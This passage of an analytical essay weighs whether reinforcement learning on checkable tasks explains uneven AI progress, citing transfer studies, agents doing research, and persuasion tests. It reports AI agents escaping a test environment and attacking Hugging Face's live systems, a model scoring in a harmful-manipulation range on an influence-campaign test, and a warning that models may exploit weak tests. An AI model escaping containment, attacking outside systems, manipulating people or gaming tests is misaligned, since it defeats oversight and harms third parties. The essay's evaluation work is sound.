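The middle hypothesis, that a shared cause drives some abilities and leaves others behind, could explain much of this unevenness. RL needs a huge number of graded attempts, and a program can grade millions of them cheaply and consistently, which people can't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where this works: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games that end in a win or loss. It warns that a model may still learn to exploit weak tests to pass without solving the problem.

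The rows with the fastest progress in the first table fit this list. Exam questions and factual questions answered from memory also fit, since exams have answer keys and we can check facts against a database, but scores on both barely moved. My guess is that automatic checking is necessary for this kind of rapid progress but not sufficient. RL can improve a long search in which the model tries things and discards what fails, but it can't help a model recall a fact that was never in its training data.

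Computer use may have risen less than mathematics because its practice tasks are harder to build. In OSWorld 2.0, programs do almost all the checking, and a model's judgement accounts for only 11.5% of the total score. But trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks by hand, and the team had to build 31 imitation websites, including email and a bank. When the team asked a language model to invent tasks, it produced shallow ones with unrealistic documents and loopholes in the scoring. Making a million practice tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0 would be much harder than making a million algebra problems. This work can become easier, and the rise in scores since June may be a sign that developers have started doing it.

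AI research includes both tasks with a fixed score and open-ended work, so agents' abilities at the two can be compared within a single field. Agents have already beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research without such a score, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running Opus 4.8, worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of credit for the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

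The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had thought of directions much like those the human researchers took, but dismissed them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold failed in nearly all the same ways.

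The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers found later, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain these failures. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats. One would expect this from models whose training rarely rewarded abandoning a plan and starting again, but outsiders can't check whether that is the reason.

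Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The rejections are evidence about the models of mid-2026 and may not apply to their successors. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Mathematical research has gone much better, and computers can check its proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, then spent 17 more formalising it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. At the time of their account, mathematicians were still reviewing the proof, partly because a person has to confirm that the formal statement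 expresses the intended claim.

This contrast seems to favour the middle hypothesis, but the budgets differed by a factor of more than a thousand. By an outside estimate, the mathematical run would have cost an ordinary customer several million dollars, while each AI research agent used less than $1,500 of model credit. Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran groups of agents on problems in optimisation and physical science, and have found no major scientific error in the output they have checked so far. They estimate that a full review would take months, and it is hard to judge how good agents are when they produce work faster than anyone can check it.

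### Whether the training transfers

The general and middle hypotheses differ in their predictions about transfer. If RL on checkable tasks improves only similar tasks, the gap between the fast fields and the rest will widen. Two groups have tested for transfer in small open-weight models.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, one by RL with a reward for correct answers and the other by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Both became far better at mathematics, and the RL version also improved elsewhere. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. Its gains were small in medicine (37.6% to 40.2%) and in following instructions (69.2% to 70.0%). The imitation version also improved at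 science, but fell to 21.9% on programming and 42.3% on following instructions.

Some of these gains probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Before training, the model scored 10.7% on a planning test, and both methods raised the score to more than 65%. Such large gains from two very different methods suggest that the untrained model was more capable than its score indicated.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared RL on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, with RL on open-ended conversation. Conversation has no correct answers, so a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, graded the replies. Both runs started from the same four-billion-parameter model and used 5,000 prompts. The scores are percentages.

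| Test | Before RL | After RL on mathematics | After RL on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (MATH500)** | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| **Programming (HumanEval)** | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| **Graduate-level science (GPQA)** | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| **Conversation (AlpacaEval 2)** | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| **Conversation (Arena-Hard)** | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised programming scores by 24 points, although the training problems contained almost no code. On the conversation tests, it produced 45% and 71% of the gains from training on conversation directly. These conversation gains are larger than the middle hypothesis would predict outside the checkable cluster, but well short of complete transfer.

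The last column is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because training on conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, without any automatically checked answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like. They also found that most of the gain on checkable tasks came from the first 1,000 prompts. Such brief training may largely have brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

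Training on mathematics kept a small lead (14.3% against 11.7%) on competition exams, the hardest mathematics in the study. Frontier developers care most about problems at the edge of what their models can do, and they run RL on a far larger scale. The advantage of checkable tasks might appear only under those conditions, because a reward model would have trouble distinguishing a correct solution to such a hard problem from a plausible mistake. Neither study tested cyber skills or models near the frontier.

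If transfer at the frontier is as wide as in these experiments, the first two hypotheses become hard to tell apart. RL on checkable tasks would then help raise general ability, and a model trained only on mathematics and code would also get better at conversation. Such training may also extend to fields without a reliable checker. *RLPR* (2025) proposes a reward for these fields based on how probable the model finds a known good answer after it has reasoned about the question. Somebody must still supply that answer, so the method would do little for original research.

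### ARC-AGI-3 and persuasion as tests of the hypothesis

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to contain tasks that models could not solve by practicing on other tasks. The rise in scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is therefore good evidence that models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, which is close to what Dreyfus said machines could not do. It also counts against the view that each display of ability has a separate cause, unless developers trained specifically for this test.

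Developers could have trained for the hidden games without seeing any of them. Games are scored automatically, so a developer can generate thousands of similar ones and run RL on them. The middle hypothesis therefore predicts the same rise as the general one. To tell the two hypotheses apart, a developer would have to say whether it trained on such games, or a tester would have to find tasks that require the same kind of learning but have no automatic score.

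The scaffold also affects the score. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the same model on the same day with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts, and the model scored 99.9%, 37 points above the like-for-like score. How a model stores and retrieves what it has already seen therefore accounts for at least part of its shortfall from a perfect score.

In July 2026, Epoch AI reported little evidence that models improved with practice when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from the other game, because working out a game's rules once is different from getting steadily better at it over many attempts. But a program can score the board game's outcomes too, so this is another checkable field in which an ability has been slow to appear. Newer models may do better.

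Models have become very good at persuasion, even though no program can check whether an argument has changed somebody's mind. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This rules out the crude version of the middle hypothesis, in which models become very good only at what a program can grade.

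The persuasion study doesn't rule out a milder claim, that checkable skills rise fastest, because it measured persuasiveness at only one date. Models may have been persuasive for some time, since developers have long trained them on human preferences, and people may well prefer replies that convince them. Later measurements don't establish a trend either. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and its targets were simulated people. Running the same persuasion test with real people on models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 would show whether persuasion has improved as fast as mathematical ability.

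### What a single report can show

One genuine success proves that a system can do something, and later systems usually can too, but a failure shows only that a particular model, with a particular scaffold and budget, didn't do it that time. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore ask researchers to publish failures with the model and the date, so that others can try again when new models arrive.

Successes have a different weakness as evidence, because people choose which ones to announce. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference, report the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Similarly, solving a hundred previously unsolved mathematical problems would be a much higher success rate if the model had attempted 120 than if it had attempted 10,000. A list of successes shows what a model can do, but without the number of attempts, readers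 can't tell how often it succeeds.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Incidents like this show that an ability exists, but they don't show what caused it or how fast it is rising. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that this one reflected poor configuration. In his view, OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents properly, a precaution other organisations take routinely, and the attack was tedious automation of familiar tricks.

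Poor isolation gave the agents a way out, but they still had to find and use it. Crowcroft's criticism does weaken the case that the attack shows a leap in ability, because nobody knows how many earlier models would have escaped from the same environment. OpenAI could find out by rebuilding that environment on a closed network, with the same gap in its defences, and running models from 2024 onwards inside it.
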